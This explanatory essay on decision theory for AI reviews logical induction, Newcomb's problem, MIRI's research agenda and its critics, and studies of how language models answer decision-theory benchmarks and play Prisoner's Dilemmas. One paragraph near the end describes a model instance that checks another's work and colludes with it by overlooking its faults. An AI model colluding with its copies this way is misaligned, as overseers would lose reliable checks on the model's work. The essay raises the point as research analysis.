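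One proposed method has the agent search for proofs of statements such as "if my algorithm outputs this policy, the result is that outcome", starting with the best outcome. Against the researcher with the stolen code, the agent first looks for a policy that leads to no loss, finds a proof that refusing does, and refuses. The method can fail when applied to other programs. For example, a program might always output "low" when "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The search can prove that the program doesn't output "medium", and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything. It can therefore also prove "if the program outputs 'medium', it earns 3", and pick "medium" as the best choice.

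Even when the search works, predicting others well can leave an agent worse off. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a person and an updateless agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person expects the agent to foresee any choice and adapt to it, so the person writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets $1 while the person gets $9.

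### Credences about mathematics

An agent that reasons about what its own algorithm will output is uncertain about a mathematical fact. The axioms of probability don't allow this kind of uncertainty, just as they don't allow uncertainty about unproved theorems. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate it with a ball dropped into a complex machine that has two exits. Someone may know exactly how the machine works and still not know which exit the ball will take, because working it out would take too long.

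Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is a theory of credence for such reasoners. It treats credences as prices in a market that runs forever. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each mathematical statement, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true. The traders are all the strategies that a computer could carry out reasonably quickly. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

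For example, suppose a share pays $1 if a particular digit of π is a 7, and the reasoner keeps pricing these shares at 30 cents for digits too remote for anyone to calculate yet. If about one in ten of those digits turns out to be a 7, a trader can get rich by selling the reasoner shares. A logical inductor would learn to set the price at about 10 cents, and would change it once it had time to calculate the digit.

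This is a weaker version of the Dutch book argument, because a logical inductor only has to withstand bookmakers with limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and that their prices approach coherent probabilities in the limit. But the guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm they constructed is far too slow to use.

Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, hoped to rebuild decision theory in a similar way. Demski pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern assume probability to derive expected utility, while the Dutch book argument assumes something like expected utility to derive probability, so combining the two arguments doesn't justify both ideas. A single argument from sure losses might justify both, and weakening it might then produce a decision theory for agents with limited computing power.

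Garrabrant was not optimistic. As far as Garrabrant could tell, Dutch books had not led to the discovery of logical induction, and the connection became clear only afterwards. The more important objection was that expected utility is already well understood, but an agent that is part of the world it reasons about raises problems beyond how to apply expected utility with less computing power. Extending the theorems might yield preferences over worlds that contain the agent, but Garrabrant thought this would still be very far from a solution. Demski replied that the foundations of expected utility were less solid than they looked, and hoped at least for a theory under which agents uncertain about mathematics would choose consistently over time.

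Newcomb's problem supports Garrabrant's second objection. Causal and evidential agents can have the same complete, transitive preferences over sums of money and still disagree about how many boxes to take, so a better argument for the axioms would not settle which decision theory is right. Logical induction has also proved hard to combine with updateless decision theory. As Demski later explained, an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, which are supposed to cover everything it might learn. A logical inductor starts out ignorant and develops its ideas over time, so its earliest beliefs are a poor basis for choosing policies.

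### What is the research for?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said that its research on decision theory is meant to fill gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, and that installing the right decision theory in an AI was never the aim. He sees the strange advice that the causal and evidential theories give as a symptom of those gaps. Builders who knew no probability theory could still use trial and error to produce a machine that reasons with probabilities, as evolution did with people. But they would find it hard to predict which designs were safe or to trace a fault to its cause. Nate Soares compares the theory to the law of gravity, which makes it much easier to design a rocket even though it looks nothing like one.

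Soares and Fallenstein compare the problem to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, doesn't determine what comes next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but after that programmers knew what their shortcuts were approximating.

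*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates several reasons people have given for this kind of research. Dai made the modest claim that studying decision theory helps people understand how flawed decision procedures in AI could cause failures. Bensinger's bolder argument, which MIRI calls "deconfusion", holds in its full form that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI until people are less confused about agency. Others hope for a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from scratch, or even to predict how any AI will behave, including one whose workings nobody understands.

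Rohin Shah, who also criticised coherence arguments, doubted that this research would matter for the first powerful AI systems. Shah observed that updateless decision theory and logical induction contribute little to understanding the Go program AlphaGo or the video-game program OpenAI Five, and expected the same of later systems. Shah argued that even if an ideal theory exists, researchers would have to find it, understand it and apply it to machine learning before someone built powerful AI by other means. Shah preferred to make trained systems safe directly and then use them to help with the theory. Richard Ngo questioned the underlying assumption that a simple and powerful theory of intelligence exists.

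Another researcher told Shah that probability theory, game theory and even causal decision theory had contributed a lot to programs like AlphaGo's successor, so a better theory might be just as useful. Shah agreed that this was possible but thought it unlikely to happen quickly.

Developments so far support Shah's forecast. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, and nobody wrote a decision theory into them. This counts heavily against the hope of building the first advanced AI from a precise theory. It counts less against Bensinger's view, because he allowed that people could build such systems without understanding them and worried about what would follow. But his view is also harder to test because it is compatible with either outcome.

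### What language models do with Newcomb's problem

Trained models express views on these problems. DTBench, a benchmark written mainly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, contains 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory implies about a case, and 130 about what the model would recommend. According to Epoch AI, random guessing scores 40% on the first set. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 98%.

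In the second set, Anthropic found while testing Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 still includes a decision theory evaluation among the alignment tests. But the evidential and functional theories agree on most DTBench questions, so the models may be moving towards either. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose the functional theory 100 times out of 100 when asked directly. The informal tests in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* also fit the functional theory, which recommends both taking one box and smoking.

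This agreement is weak evidence that the functional theory is right. Much of the discussion of the theory took place on the online forum LessWrong, where one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in a 2013 survey. The models may have picked up their views from discussions like those.

Models behave less uniformly in games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku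 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven games out of ten, and then less often as similarity rose further, until it stopped cooperating.

The written reasoning of the models that cooperated suggests they were mostly pursuing their own payoff rather than being kind. Many read the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. They then had to guess what the other player would do the rest of the time. With the payoffs in the earlier table, a model that expects defection the rest of the time should cooperate when the score is above 50%, while one that expects the opposite of its own move should cooperate only above 75%.

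Some of the cooperation had a poor basis. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated in some games when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were pure noise. A causal theorist would call all of this cooperation a mistake, and even an evidential theorist should object to cooperation based on a meaningless number.

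### How training can change a model's decision theory

Developers could change these attitudes without meaning to. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on games against a copy of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The training procedure sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that did better than the group.

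Suppose eight of the answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator is scored against seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages about −0.07, while each defector is scored against eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though a model scores 1 against itself if it always cooperates and 0 if it always defects. Each answer is scored with the others held fixed, just as a causal agent holds its copy's choice fixed.

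Training on the games also changed Kimi's answers to questions about decision theory. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal theory as the correct one. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from evidential to causal and only 2 switched the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, Kimi answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training. The experimenters designed the set-up to make the effect easy to find. They don't know how large it would be in commercial training, where agents seldom play exact copies of themselves and the pressure is likely to be weaker and noisier.

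It isn't obvious whether developers should want models to cooperate with their copies. Such cooperation can avoid wasteful conflicts. But developers also use one instance of a model to check another's work, and an instance that reasons "if I overlook its faults, it will overlook mine" will do this badly. A causal agent would have less reason to collude in this way. In their examples, Soares and Fallenstein take the agent's goals for granted, and better decisions serve those goals. If the goals are bad, a better decision theory could make the agent more dangerous.

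### Leaving the problem to AI

MIRI no longer leads this research. It parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Others continue the mathematical work. Infra-Bayesian agents, for example, use a set of probability functions instead of one and choose the policy with the best worst-case expected utility across the set, partly to handle environments that contain predictors.

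Much current work measures trained models. Cooper and colleagues, most of whom work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, hope that AI systems will soon help with research on AI risk, including questions no experiment can settle. DTBench is one of three tests they use to see whether models reason well enough about such questions. Using AI systems in this way is close to the plan Shah preferred.

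Soares and Fallenstein considered a similar plan in 2015, in case the theory proved too hard for people to finish in time. An AI could work out which decision theory its developers would have chosen after more thought. They warned that the developers would first have to trust the AI to make that decision well, and doubted that the decision theory of the time was enough even for this. A model that scores 98% on DTBench's factual questions can say what each theory recommends, but the benchmark has no answer key for its 130 questions about which recommendation to follow.
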